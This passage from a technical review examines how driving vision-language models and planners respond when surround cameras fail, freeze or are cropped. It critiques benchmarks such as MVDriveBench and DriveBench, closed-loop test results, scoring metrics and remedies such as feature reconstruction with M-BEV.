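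In one test, Qwen2.5-7B received only the front view, to check whether one camera could replace the full set. In another, it received the six views tiled into one image for each moment instead of as separate frames. The table shows its accuracy on nuScenes questions.

| Question type | Six cameras, separate frames | Six cameras, tiled | Front camera only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting | 27.5% | 38.0% | 18.7% |
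| Spatial relations | 45.9% | 46.3% | 41.5% |
| Time | 21.6% | 26.2% | 21.6% |
| Order of events | 24.4% | 39.6% | 32.0% |

Counting suffers most without the other cameras, as expected for a task that requires adding up objects all around the car. The unchanged score on questions about time means little, because the model already did no better than guessing. The model improved at ordering events, and Shah and colleagues suggest this is because dropping five views removed distracting material. The published percentages fit a set of 250 questions, so the gain is 19 questions, which could be partly luck.

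Tiling the same six views raised the score for the order of events by 15.2 points, twice as much as removing five cameras did. How the images are packed can therefore matter more than which cameras are present. A test that both removes a camera and changes the layout can't separate the two effects.

Shah and colleagues think the front-only run confirms that the questions need several cameras. The results support this for counting questions. But they tested only one small model, and it was close to guessing on half of the question types, so the run provides little evidence about question types other than counting.

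### MVDriveBench: six cameras against one

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues published a much larger comparison. Their benchmark, MVDriveBench, has 4,303 questions about six-camera driving videos. They tested 23 models on it, then repeated the questions with only the front video.

To select clips in which the front view is not enough, Liu and colleagues gave only the wide-angle front video to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model from Alibaba. They prompted it to consider the ego vehicle's motion and the surrounding traffic, and then to decide whether a driver would need other views and at which moment. For each five-second clip selected, a model described the scene in detail from all six views and then wrote 12 questions about it. People removed the faulty questions.

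Answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions had to match the correct answer exactly, and an LLM judge, Qwen3-8B, scored the other answers from 0 to 1. The table gives average scores out of 100 for eight of the models. "Cross-view" questions ask whether what happens in one camera's view is consistent with another's, and "planning" questions ask what the ego vehicle should do.

| Model | Overall, six cameras | Overall, front only | Change | Cross-view, six cameras | Cross-view, front only | Planning, front only |
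| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 78.8 | −1.3 | 76.7 | 76.5 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5 | 78.7 | 77.2 | −1.5 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 96.5 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.3 | 78.4 | +0.1 | 78.0 | 87.3 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.9 | 73.9 | −2.0 | 80.9 | 77.1 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 74.7 | 59.6 | −15.1 | 70.0 | 37.0 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.3 | 65.1 | −9.2 | 89.4 | 42.7 | 98.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 71.2 | 55.6 | −15.6 | 91.1 | 40.5 | 97.0 |
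| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.4 | 52.4 | −17.0 | 63.5 | 16.5 | 98.3 |

People scored 88.5 overall with six cameras. Liu and colleagues don't report how people did with only the front view.

Planning scores hardly depend on the other cameras. With the front view alone, 19 of the 23 models score above 90. With six cameras, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1-7B scores 98.6 on planning, above the human score of 95.9, although its overall score is only 45.7. Liu and colleagues conclude that models answer these questions from general driving knowledge instead of the scene. This is consistent with DriveBench, where stock advice earned high planning scores.

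Questions about objects are more sensitive to missing views. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score falls from 61.3 to 23.2 on identifying the key objects and from 42.3 to 15.1 on tracking them. Many of these questions require the side and rear cameras, at least for this model.

### Good inference or easy questions

GPT-5.5 loses only 1.3 points when five of its six camera views are removed. It may be good at inferring the rest of the scene from the front view. That view was a wide-angle video, so the model could have tracked a car that dropped back out of the frame or inferred dense traffic behind from dense traffic ahead. Alternatively, most of the questions may be answerable without the missing views, because the front view shows the answer or the question's wording reveals it.

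Liu and colleagues' benchmark could contain many questions that can be answered from the front view alone. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was used to judge whether whole clips required several views before any questions existed, and a question may not require the rear camera even if its clip does. The judgments also depended on that model's ability, and a stronger model might have required only the front view. Human reviewers checked the questions for errors, but Liu and colleagues don't mention removing those that could be answered from the front view. They do calculate the share of questions in each category that require several views, which implies that some don't.

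The cross-view scores are the hardest to explain as good inference. A front video can suggest that there is a car behind, but it can't show whether an object leaving the rear view reappears in the left rear view. Yet GPT-5.5 scores 76.5 on these questions without those views, and Gemini-3-Pro scores nine points higher without them than with them.

Some of the scores suggest that a fixed answer would do well on the cross-view questions. With six cameras, three models score exactly 14.6 on them, and with the front view alone, four score exactly 14.3. Different models rarely make the same number of mistakes by chance, so these models were probably all giving the same answer to every question. If most of the questions are yes/no, which the paper doesn't specify, a model that always gave the opposite answer would score about 85. InternVL3-78B's 91.1 would then be only about six points higher than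 a constant answer.

This would also change how to interpret its fall to 40.5, which Liu and colleagues cite as evidence that surround views are crucial. A model that lost the other cameras and began to answer "no, that isn't visible" would lose points in the same way, even though its answers would arguably be more honest.

An overall score can also stay almost the same while the answers behind it change. Gemini-3-Pro's total changes by 0.1 points, but it loses 14.8 on key objects and 10.5 on relative motion, and gains on cross-view consistency, critical events and planning. Its planning score rises from 93.9 with six cameras to a perfect score with one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lose points in all twelve categories, but never more than four. Neither explanation predicts such an even loss, and finding its cause would require checking the individual answers.

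A model may also lose little without the other cameras because it made little use of them to begin with. CrossView and the front-camera bias that Wang and colleagues observed both give some reason to suspect this.

Easy questions seem to explain most of the small losses better than good inference does, though inference may account for some correct answers. One control would be to run the same questions with no video. If GPT-5.5 still scored in the seventies, the wording of the questions would explain most of its result. If its score dropped to 40, the front view must have contributed a lot, and the next step would be to give people only the front video to see which questions they can answer without the other cameras.

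Liu and colleagues replaced the video with captions, and all the models did worse on the cross-view questions. This test doesn't settle what models can infer from the remaining views when some are missing, because captions of six views still describe what the side and rear cameras recorded.

The most direct test of inference would use pairs of clips that look alike from the front but differ at the side, for example with and without a car in the left lane. A model with only the front view can't get both right except by luck. If one camera fails and the model still has the other five views, it might get both right if part of the car is visible in one of them.

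### Five cameras left out, or one camera lost

Front-only scores are a poor guide to what happens when a single camera fails. Leaving out five cameras removes far more of the scene, including the neighbouring views from which a model could infer some of what is missing, so in that respect the test is too harsh.

In other respects it is too easy, because the front camera, which most driving questions depend on, is always available. The model receives a front video, which is a common kind of input and has no visible defects. If the front view also fills the frame that six views used to share, the model may get more detail from it.

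Unlike a front-only test, a dead back-left camera would leave one black tile among five good ones. The prompt would still describe six working cameras, so the model would have to detect the black tile to adjust its answer. A model could do well on a front-only test because it handles front videos well, yet still report a clear left lane when the back-left tile is black.

### Removing each camera in turn

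No published test seems to have removed one camera at a time from a driving VLM and compared questions that depend on that camera with questions that don't. Javadov and colleagues came closest when they tested models with two sets of three views. All ten models were more accurate with the set that contained the supporting view, by a median of 27.9 points. Yet in 59.3% of cases, a model gave the same answer with either set as with all six views.

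GPT-5.6 Terra made only 13 errors in 110 attempts with half of the cameras. Even if all 13 occurred when the supporting view was missing, it still answered at least 39 of the 52 labelled questions correctly without that view. That is 75%, compared with 25% for guessing. The model may have inferred the answers from the other three views, or the questions may have been easy to guess. Like MVDriveBench, this test did not include a run without images to distinguish between these explanations.

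These questions also leave out many of the cases where inference should work. Wang and colleagues wrote each question to have one correct camera and excluded any for which no single view was clearly the best. This probably removed many vehicles that were visible in two overlapping views or moving from one view to the next.

A better test would include such cases and sort questions by what the surviving cameras show. For a dead back-left camera, the sorting could look like this:

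| Where the evidence is | Example | A good answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a working view | A traffic light ahead | The same as before |
| Partly in a neighbouring view | A silver car at the edge of the back view | Reports the car and the view that shows it |
| In a neighbouring view a moment ago | A motorcycle that has just left the back view | Gives its last known position and warns that it may still be close |
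| Only in the lost view | A cyclist waiting on a side road | States that there is no image of that area |

Much of the sorting could be automatic. Wang and colleagues project each road user's 3D box onto the six images and count the road user as visible in any image the box overlaps. This method also counts vehicles hidden behind a lorry as visible, so a person would still have to check the results.

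Each question would run with all six views and again with each camera removed. For camera *c*, the effect of the lost evidence is

*D*<sub>*c*</sub> = (drop in accuracy on questions that depend on *c*) − (drop in accuracy on questions that don't)

The subtraction removes any general drop in accuracy caused by a black tile or a changed layout. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 45% on questions that depend on the back-left camera and from 80% to 74% on the others. Then *D*<sub>*c*</sub> is 35 − 6 = 29 points.

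A run without images shows how much of the remaining 45% accuracy comes from inference. If the model gets 40% of the dependent questions right from the text alone, the five remaining views added at most five points. This gain should be larger for vehicles that extend into a neighbouring view than for those wholly inside the gap. If it is equally large for both, the model is probably relying on general expectations about traffic.

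These comparisons only work if the answers are balanced. The left lane should contain a vehicle in half of the questions about it and be clear in the other half, so that a model that always reports a clear lane scores no better than chance. The scoring should also count abstentions separately.

About 200 questions per camera, each dependent on that camera's view, would be enough to measure a change in accuracy to within roughly 10 points. For six cameras, that makes 1,200 questions, and each could also serve as a comparison when an unrelated camera fails. With seven sets of images and one run without images, a model would give 9,600 answers, less than half as many as in DriveBench. Writing the questions would take more work than running them, because so few existing questions depend on the rear-facing cameras.

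## Effects of lost cameras and frozen frames on the planned path

DriveBench and MVDriveBench score text answers, and Xie and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to models that output a path. A VLA has much the same encoder and language model as a VLM, so it may also keep producing its usual output without an image. But it usually receives the ego vehicle's speed and recent motion as well, which stay available when every camera fails. These inputs can keep a car in its lane for a while, but can also make a planner look much better in a test than it would be on a road.

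### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test replays a recorded drive. The model plans a path at each moment, and the tester compares it with the path the human driver took. The usual measure is the L2 error, the distance in metres between the planned and actual positions, averaged over one, two and three seconds ahead. The model's path doesn't affect what happens next, because later images come from the recording.

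In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the vehicle follows the planned path and the next images are taken from its new position. If the car has drifted half a metre to the left, its next plan starts from there.

Open-loop errors can stay small without images because cars usually keep moving at about the same speed and in the same direction. A program that assumes constant speed places a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) 41.7 metres ahead after three seconds. If the driver is accelerating gently, at 0.2 m/s², the program's L2 error, averaged over predictions at one, two and three seconds, is 0.47 metres. If a pedestrian steps out and the driver brakes at 6 m/s², the error is 13.5 metres. But if such braking occurs in only one test moment in a thousand, it adds 1.4 centimetres to the average error across the test.

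Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, measured how well a planner performs without cameras. They used NAVSIM, which scores paths planned from recorded scenes on a scale from 0 to 100 for safety, comfort and progress. A small network that received only the vehicle's own state scored 65.5 overall and 78.9 in Las Vegas, while the planners with cameras scored between 83.4 and 91.2 overall. Holding the current velocity scored 20.7 overall, so the network had learned a good deal about how people drive, even without images.

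### A planner with no image

In May 2026, He and colleagues tested Impromptu-VLA, a front-camera VLA with 3 billion parameters, without its camera image. The model still received the car's speed and past motion. They measured L2 error on nuScenes recordings and safety in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that stages dangerous situations, running each situation 30 times. A higher safety score is better, and a run in which the car leaves the road scores zero. The table shows some of their results.

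| Input | L2 error | Safety score | Collisions | Left the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal image | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% | 1.5% |
| Random noise | 0.323 m | 1.471 | 73.7% | 5.4% |
| No image | 0.333 m | 1.328 | 79.3% | 0.9% |
| Image downsampled by 90% | 0.319 m | 1.066 | 85.0% | 1.7% |
| 50% of visual tokens removed (FastV) | 0.318 m | 1.284 | 79.0% | 3.5% |
| 90% of visual tokens removed (FastV) | 0.329 m | 1.456 | 75.5% | 0.7% |
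| Visual tokens shuffled in large blocks | 0.325 m | 1.680 | 73.1% | 1.7% |

(FastV is a method for discarding the visual tokens that matter least by a set criterion.)

Removing the image increases the L2 error by 2.2 centimetres (7.1%) and lowers the safety score by 14.6%. He et al. conclude that closed-loop driving depends more on vision than open-loop errors suggest. They think the record of past motion explains why the open-loop errors barely change.

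That is plausible, but the closed-loop evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. The model crashed in more than three quarters of the runs even with a normal image, so it had little room to get worse. Assuming no run counts as both a collision and a road departure, 78.1% of runs failed with the image, 79.1% with noise and 80.2% with no image. The safety score worsened more, probably because it also accounts for the car's speed at impact.

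The scores also vary in ways that are hard to explain by the loss of visual information alone. Removing half of the visual tokens with FastV lowered the safety score by 17.4%, while removing 90% of them lowered it by only 6.4%. Shuffling the tokens in large blocks raised it by 8.0%, which He and colleagues suggest may reflect more cautious driving. The 14.6% effect of removing the image is within this range of variation.

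Performance dropped most with a heavily downsampled image, even more than with no image. Without an image, a planner must rely on the vehicle's past motion, but a very poor image may lead it to plan differently. This result matters for cameras that fail partially, although it comes from only one model.

One run shows the image's contribution more clearly. The simulator had placed a stationary vehicle in the ego vehicle's path. The model began to slow down when it had the image, but without the image it stayed close to the path the human driver had taken in the original recording, where there was no obstacle. That path would have scored well in an open-loop test on the recording.

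Impromptu-VLA has only one camera, so the experiment shows what happens when all vision is lost, but not how a planner performs when the back-left camera fails and five others keep working.

### Losing part of the surround view

Huang and colleagues come closer to that case in several smaller tests. They used Bench2Drive, a set of closed-loop routes in the CARLA driving simulator, and blacked out a random rectangle in every camera image. At the lower of two severity levels, the share of routes with a collision rose by about 30 percentage points for models with only forward-facing cameras, but stayed level or fell for models with six cameras. At the higher level, every model failed, and Huang and colleagues conclude that redundant cameras help only up to a point. However, the rectangles left part of every view intact, so no six-camera model lost its whole view in any direction.

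Another test cropped the camera images to the central 60% of their width and height. SimLingo, a VLA with one front camera, then collided on three of 15 routes (20%), up from none, and TCP, a planner without a language model, collided on six (40%), up from one (6.7%). Both models still covered about as much of their routes as before, so a score based on progress would not have shown the increase in collisions. ORION, another VLA, instead got stuck more often, on five of 15 routes rather than one, which is safer than colliding but can still be dangerous on a busy road.

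Only one of the tests removed whole cameras from a driving VLA that can use several. Alpamayo-1.5 planned from recorded scenes using only its front view. Its plans stayed as consistent from one moment to the next as before, but their agreement with the human driver's direction of turn fell from 95.4% to 91.5%, so disagreements nearly doubled. A monitor that only checks whether successive plans agree would not have detected the missing views.

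LTF, a planner without a language model, drove a real car using a front view and two side views. It completed a 143-metre route with a right turn in all five trips. When Huang and colleagues blacked out only the side views, the car left its lane in both trips, and the safety driver took over after 46 and 48 metres.

An open-loop check had shown little sign of the problem. On a human-driven trip, the paths LTF planned with black side views were a median of 0.77 metres from the driven path. That is nearly all the room a car 1.8 metres wide has in a 3.5-metre lane, where it has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. In the open-loop check, each new plan started from where the human had driven the car, whereas in closed loop each plan starts with the error left by the previous one.

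The side views weren't necessary for this route, since DriveVLA-W0, which uses only a front camera, finished it in four of five trips. LTF's failure may therefore come less from the missing information from the side cameras than from feeding the planner two black images in place of street views. DriveBench's experiment with zeroed pixels and zeroed features has the same ambiguity. Two trips by one planner are also very little evidence, even though both ended at almost the same spot.

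### Vehicles that approach from the side or rear

Some driving models, such as SteerVLA, plan from a single front view and have no side or rear cameras. In *SteerVLA*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe failures with vehicles that approach from the side or rear. They don't count these failures, but the model's scores in unusual situations are consistent with them. SteerVLA averages 91.9 out of 100 across eleven kinds of unusual situation. Its lowest scores are 72.1 when a crossing vehicle runs a red light and 76.0 when it has to yield to an emergency vehicle, which may come from behind. Each kind of situation has only five routes.

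A model can get a high closed-loop score on Bench2Drive without a view behind the car. SteerVLA, which has no such view, has an overall driving score of 90.7, while three VLAs with several cameras score between 74.2 and 78.8. On merging, which seems to call for side and rear views, SteerVLA scores 56.3, while the multi-camera models DriveMoE and ORION score 34.7 and 25.0. The models also differ in training and design, so the comparison doesn't show that extra views are useless.

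To test whether models that answer questions better also drive more safely, Liu and colleagues ran the specialist driving and robotics models from MVDriveBench in AlpaSim. This simulator reconstructs real streets and renders images from all the cameras as the car follows the model's path. Models with higher question scores generally drove more safely. For example, MiMo-VL-7B-SFT scored 54.4 on questions and 0.90 on safety, while Cosmos-Reason2-8B scored 51.3 and 0.89.

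This pattern excludes Alpamayo-R1-10B, which Liu and colleagues treat as an outlier. They explain that training it to plan paths greatly improved its actions but weakened its general question answering. That explanation is reasonable, but it is also a good reason to include the model. If such training can improve driving while weakening question answering, a question-answering test is a poor guide to the models most likely to drive a car. The specialist models' scores in the main question table also span less than nine points, and Liu and colleagues give no correlation coefficient in their text. They left all the cameras on in the simulation, so it doesn't show whether a model that answers badly without a view also drives badly without it.

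### What a frozen frame hides

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its front camera freezes when a stopped lorry is 30 metres ahead. The car travels 6.9 metres every half second, so the lorry is 23 metres away after half a second and 16.1 metres away after a full second, but the image still shows it at 30 metres. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 16.1 metres to stop, so it will hit the lorry if it starts braking any later.

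A model that receives a history of frames can use it to estimate what a lost frame would have shown. If the model has received images of a lorry at 44, 37 and 30 metres, half a second apart, and the next image is black, it can estimate from the earlier distances that the lorry is now 23 metres away.

The same history can make a frozen frame worse. After one second of freezing, a model that takes three frames at half-second intervals has three identical images, all with the lorry at 30 metres. The ego vehicle is still travelling at 50 km/h, and a lorry that stays 30 metres ahead of it would have to be moving at the same speed, so the stopped lorry now looks like moving traffic. The lane markings and buildings also stay still in these images, so a model or program that compares them with the vehicle's speed would detect the fault.

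The DriveBench test that gave Qwen2-VL 7B two earlier keyframes also included clean images, so it provides some evidence on whether history helps.

| Input | Clean images | All images black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current frame only | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Current frame and two earlier ones | 61.0% | 51.5% |

Accuracy with clean images rises by two points, or four questions out of 200, which could easily be chance. The accuracy gap between clean and black images grows from 2.5 to 9.5 points, but mostly because the score on black images falls. Xie and colleagues note that history can help the model but doesn't stop it from guessing. They didn't test damaged histories because producing all 15 kinds of damage for the extra frames would have required too many resources. A black current frame after two clean ones would have shown whether the model can use earlier frames to make up for a missing one,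 and a current frame that repeats an old one would have shown whether it can detect a freeze.

### Tests with stale images

Huang and colleagues ran what appears to be the only closed-loop driving test of frozen images so far. In Bench2Drive, they froze the camera input in random bursts of up to one second or up to three seconds, while the model kept replanning with current speed and position. Collision rates stayed close to normal.

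Stale commands were much more dangerous. In another test, the car repeated its last steering and speed command whenever a new plan took longer than half a second, and SimLingo collided on 80% to 90% of routes. Huang and colleagues infer that a control loop can work with an old image if it acts on the car's current state. A car that tracks a planned path can steer back towards it after drifting, while one that repeats a command keeps the same steering even as it drifts.

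The good result for frozen images contrasts with tests by Suh and colleagues, in which robot arms nearly always failed when the camera overlooking the scene froze. In those tests, the images stayed frozen, whereas the bursts in Bench2Drive ended within three seconds. Random bursts also usually occur when little is happening, so the average collision rate may obscure the effect of the rare burst that begins just before a car ahead brakes. A better test would deliberately start the freeze at such moments.

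The effect of an old plan also depends on the car's speed. When Huang and colleagues held LTF's plans for an extra half second or one second on the real car, it completed all its trips. With an extra two seconds, it failed both trips. With one extra second, the median age of the plan in use was 2.34 seconds. The car was limited to 4 metres per second, so it could travel at most 9.4 metres in that time. A car at 50 km/h covers the same distance in 0.67 seconds.

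Most simulator results leave out even the ordinary delay between image and action. *SWIFT* (2026) explains that the standard Bench2Drive test pauses the simulated world until the model has made its decision, and describes a version in which the world keeps moving during the delay. SteerVLA, for example, takes 2.51 seconds to plan on a single graphics processor, yet in the simulator it plans 20 times per simulated second. On a real road at 50 km/h, the car would travel 35 metres between taking the image and finishing the plan.

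In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four general-purpose models steer a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones at up to 3.5 metres per second. The models faced this delay too, because the car kept moving while they generated a response. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past halfway. Common failures included acting on old images and misjudging which side of a line of cones the lane was on.

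In an early version of Ramabadran and colleagues' system, the models drew a path, and the software shifted it to match the car's new position. They found that this only hid the delay. In the final version, every image comes with a timestamp and its age, so the model can allow for the distance the car has travelled since. This works for late images but would fail for a frozen camera if the software stamps each image on delivery, because an old image would then get a new timestamp.

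*FlowAD* (March 2026) tests its planner on a different kind of staleness, drawing each input frame at random from the current frame and the two before it. It reports that the planner was more robust than an earlier one, SparseDrive. None of these tests freezes one camera while the others stay live, so it is unknown whether a driving VLA would rely on the frozen view or the live ones when they conflict.

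### Scoring paths that never arrive

A VLA that writes its path as text can produce something that isn't a path, such as an apology or a broken list of numbers. Ordinary L2 errors and collision rates leave such outputs out of the average, so a model can improve its score by failing on the hardest frames. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, introduced a benchmark called RoboDriveBench with two measures that penalise invalid outputs:

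MCL2 = (L2 error with damage / L2 error without damage) × (1 + invalid outputs / all outputs)

MCC = (collision rate with damage / collision rate without damage) × (1 + invalid outputs / all outputs)

Both measures are percentages, and 100% means the damage made no difference. RoboDriveBench's six kinds of sensor damage are darkness, excess brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur. The benchmark doesn't include a lost camera, but an invented example shows how the measures would apply to one. Suppose one camera's view is black in 20 of 100 frames, and two models both have an L2 error of 0.50 metres when all cameras work.

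| | Always outputs a path | Outputs no path when the view is black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 error over valid paths | 0.55 m | 0.50 m |
| Invalid outputs | 0 | 20 |
| MCL2 | 1.10 × 1.00 = 110% | 1.00 × 1.20 = 120% |

The model that plans without camera input gets the better score. Without the penalty, the other model would have scored 100% and its 20 missing paths would have been left out of the result, which Liao and colleagues set out to prevent. But their measure counts a justified refusal and a garbled reply as the same failure. A VLA with a regression head never incurs the penalty, because it always outputs numbers.

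The penalty is also mild, since it can at most double the score. When Liao and colleagues added malicious text to the prompt, their own model, RoboDriveVLM, produced no valid path for 2,916 of 5,689 frames. Its collision rate on the remaining frames fell from 0.14% to 0.10%, and its MCC was 101%, which would mean the planner was about as safe as normal despite failing to produce a path for about half of the frames.

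Dividing by each model's own result on clean images can also make a less safe model look more robust, because the same increase in collisions is proportionally smaller for a model that already collided often. In rain, the planner OpenEMMA has a collision rate of 0.57% and an MCC of 98%, while RoboDriveVLM has a collision rate of 0.18% and an MCC of 129%. RoboDriveVLM therefore looks less robust, although its collision rate is about a third of OpenEMMA's.

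For a dead camera, testers would have to publish the collision rates and the number of invalid outputs alongside these ratios. They would also need to specify what the car does when it receives no valid path. It could slow to a stop or continue along the last valid path, and only a closed-loop test can show which ends in a collision.

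## Remedies and what each can and cannot restore

Software can respond to a lost camera before the image reaches the encoder, in the prompt, in the visual features, or after the model proposes a path. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on 3D detectors or robot arms, and only a few on driving VLMs.

### Detecting the fault first

A dead camera is easy to detect in a benchmark because every pixel in its image is exactly zero. On the road, a program could measure an image's average brightness and how much it varies from pixel to pixel. A street at night is dark on average but usually contains lamps or headlights, so the variation distinguishes it from a dead camera's image. A working rear camera on an unlit country road is harder to tell from a dead one because its image may be almost entirely black. Sensor noise can help, since a working camera's pixels change slightly from frame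 to frame even in the dark. But a camera with mud over the whole lens also produces noise, so it can pass this test while showing nothing of the road.

A frozen image passes any brightness test. The obvious check is the average change between successive frames,

*D*<sub>*t*</sub> = (1/*n*) × Σ |*I*<sub>*t*</sub>(*p*) − *I*<sub>*t*−1</sub>(*p*)|

where *I*<sub>*t*</sub>(*p*) is the value of pixel *p* in frame *t* and the sum runs over all *n* pixels. An exact copy gives zero. Compression can introduce small differences between copies and smooth away the noise in real frames, so in practice the check needs a threshold above zero. A car waiting at a red light in front of a wall can then fall below the threshold with every camera working. Engineers could switch the check off while the wheels are still, but a camera that froze during the wait would go undetected until the car pulled away, and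 a pedestrian may have stepped off the kerb in the meantime.

Timestamps can reveal missing frames even when the scene is stationary. At 12 images a second, a program could raise an alarm once the newest image is 170 milliseconds old. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.4 metres in that time. The timestamp must record when the image was exposed rather than when it was delivered.

*Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a racing car that acts on such alarms. Its software gives each sensor a flag, 1 for a valid and current signal and 0 for a dropout or timeout. The car makes an emergency stop if it loses its inertial sensor, its wheel-speed signal or both of its sources of absolute position (satellite navigation and lidar). If it loses only a separate velocity sensor, it continues in a degraded mode. These flags don't cover cameras, but similar logic would suit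 a surround view. A car could stop if its front camera failed, or rule out moves to the left if its back-left camera failed.

No study appears to have measured how often such checks miss a fault or raise a false alarm when screening input to a driving VLM. The fault-insertion software by Possenti and colleagues labels every faulty frame, so it would make both error rates fairly easy to measure.

### Passing the fault to the model

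Once a program has found the fault, it can add a sentence to the prompt, such as "The back-left camera has failed, so there is no image of the left lane beside and behind the vehicle." The sentence describes the missing area because a model given only the camera's name would have to work out which part of the road is missing, and models often pick the wrong camera for questions about the side of the vehicle.

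Telling a VLM which cameras are missing does not ensure that it will recognize when its remaining views are insufficient. Javadov and colleagues named the withheld cameras in every prompt. In the median test, the model called its three remaining views insufficient for 16.5% of the questions, and restoring the other views changed its answer in every one of those cases. These warnings were too rare, since restoring the views also changed many answers that the model had not flagged. Across all the tasks in the study, eight open models scored a median of 3.6 points lower when they had to assess their evidence as well as answer. Javadov and colleagues advise against relying on a model's own assessment that its views are sufficient where safety is at stake.

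A rule outside the model would be stricter. While the back-left flag is 0, a program could block any answer or path that treats the left lane as clear, whatever the model has concluded. But the rule would cover only the consequences someone listed in advance.

A flag can also act inside the model. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives each robot camera an availability flag. When the flag is 0, the model excludes that camera's tokens from attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, and an inert placeholder keeps the image's slot. This prevents tokens from a dark image from disturbing the use of the other images, and it stops those images from moving up into the wrong position, which were the two problems described earlier.

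*See What Matters* (2026) compares masked tokens with a black image, again on robot arms. With only the wrist camera left, a version that kept a small selection of visual tokens still had high success rates. The ordinary model did worse because it relied too heavily on the lost overview camera.

### Why image restoration cannot help

Restoration methods work backwards from a damaged image *y* to the original *x*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an original given the damaged image is

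*P*(*x* | *y*) ∝ *P*(*y* | *x*) × *P*(*x*)

In fog, *P*(*y* | *x*) is much higher for some originals than for others, since a faint outline of a lorry is more likely if there is a lorry. A dead camera produces the same black image whatever is on the road, so *P*(*y* | *x*) is equal for every *x*. That leaves only *P*(*x*), the probability of each street before seeing the image. A network that generates a sharp "restored" image can therefore only draw a typical street. If 5% of adjacent lanes contain a vehicle, about 5% of its images will show one, whether or not one is there. The restoration also removes the clearest sign of the fault, the black image.

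In DriveBench, Xie and colleagues propose identifying the kind of image damage first and then applying denoising suited to it. They trained this scheme for six kinds of damage, none of them camera loss. Adding Camera Crash would help the scheme identify a lost camera, but the denoiser would have no image to restore. The scheme also fails on a frozen frame, because the image is already clean.

Methods that strengthen the visual evidence during inference have the same limit. Mammen and colleagues tested one that enhances the parts of an image that the VLM already attends to. It raised Alpamayo-1.5's accuracy on nuScenes questions by 8.5 points when parts of the image were blurred to simulate an obstructed lens, but it also raised accuracy by 8.0 points on clean images, so little of the gain came from dealing with the obstruction. It lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy by about four points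 in both conditions. They did not test lost cameras, and a black image contains no evidence to enhance.

### Rebuilding a view from its neighbours

The other five cameras do carry information about a lost view, and M-BEV, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, is designed to use it. Chen and colleagues built it for 3D detectors and haven't tested it on a VLM. It works on the encoder's features and so never draws a picture of the missing street. Training proceeds as follows:

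1. The program picks cameras at random and masks their features for both the current and the previous frame. The number of masked cameras varies between rounds of training.
2. It fills the left edge of the masked view with features from the right edge of the neighbour on that side, averaged over the two frames. It fills the right edge in the same way from the other neighbour.
3. The middle, where no neighbour overlaps, gets a learned placeholder. In the best version this covers 76% of the width.
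4. A small transformer turns this patchwork into a full set of features, and training reduces the squared distance between these and the features of the real image.
5. The whole detector then trains on its normal task with views still masked. The total loss is *L*<sub>det</sub> + 0.05 × *L*<sub>rebuild</sub>, so detection counts for far more than a faithful copy.

If a camera fails, the transformer supplies the missing features. The method uses earlier frames only from neighbouring cameras, since it assumes that the failed camera's previous image is also unavailable.

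Chen and colleagues added M-BEV to two detectors. The table gives mean average precision, and "recovered" is the share of the original drop that M-BEV reverses, calculated from their results.

| Camera removed | PETRv2 | With M-BEV | Recovered | BEVStereo | With M-BEV | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front | 0.302 | 0.326 | 25% | 0.246 | 0.267 | 21% |
| Front right | 0.329 | 0.367 | 54% | 0.283 | 0.300 | 28% |
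| Front left | 0.336 | 0.363 | 44% | 0.280 | 0.297 | 27% |
| Back | 0.218 | 0.321 | 57% | 0.237 | 0.258 | 19% |
| Back left | 0.351 | 0.369 | 39% | 0.289 | 0.299 | 18% |
| Back right | 0.354 | 0.373 | 43% | 0.290 | 0.303 | 24% |

M-BEV's headline result is a gain of 10.3 points for PETRv2 without its rear camera, even though that camera should be the hardest to replace because losing it leaves the widest wedge without an image. Much of the gain probably comes from restoring PETRv2's performance on the other five views, which the loss had likely also disrupted, rather than from finding the cars behind. PETRv2's position error had risen without the rear camera, and M-BEV brought it back down from 1.02 to 0.73 metres. BEVStereo's position error barely changed when the rear camera failed, and its gain from M-BEV was only 2.1 points.

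Most of M-BEV's benefit seems to come from training with missing views. Averaged over cases where one camera is lost, PETRv2 scores 0.312 without M-BEV's changes and 0.350 with all of them. Fine-tuning with masked views but without rebuilding the missing view gives 0.337, two thirds of the improvement, while rebuilding without that fine-tuning gives only 0.313. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may be due to longer training, because the comparison lacks a detector with the same extra training on complete views. In the published examples, M-BEV finds vehicles near the edges of the lost view, where the neighbouring views overlap it, but small and distant objects in the middle remain hard to detect.

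*M²-Occ* applies the idea to models that predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, and by what. It adds a memory of typical features for cars, roads and other classes. When the rear camera is missing, it raises the overlap between predicted and actual occupied space from 23.5% to 27.9% for the model SurroundOcc. The score for road surface rises from 28.1% to 34.2%, but the score for pedestrians falls from 8.7% to 6.0% and that for traffic cones from 7.4% to 5.5%. The lower pedestrian score is a safety concern because people behind the car become harder to detect. *M²-Occ* attributes the losses to the low resolution of the overlapping edges and to fine detail lost in rebuilding.

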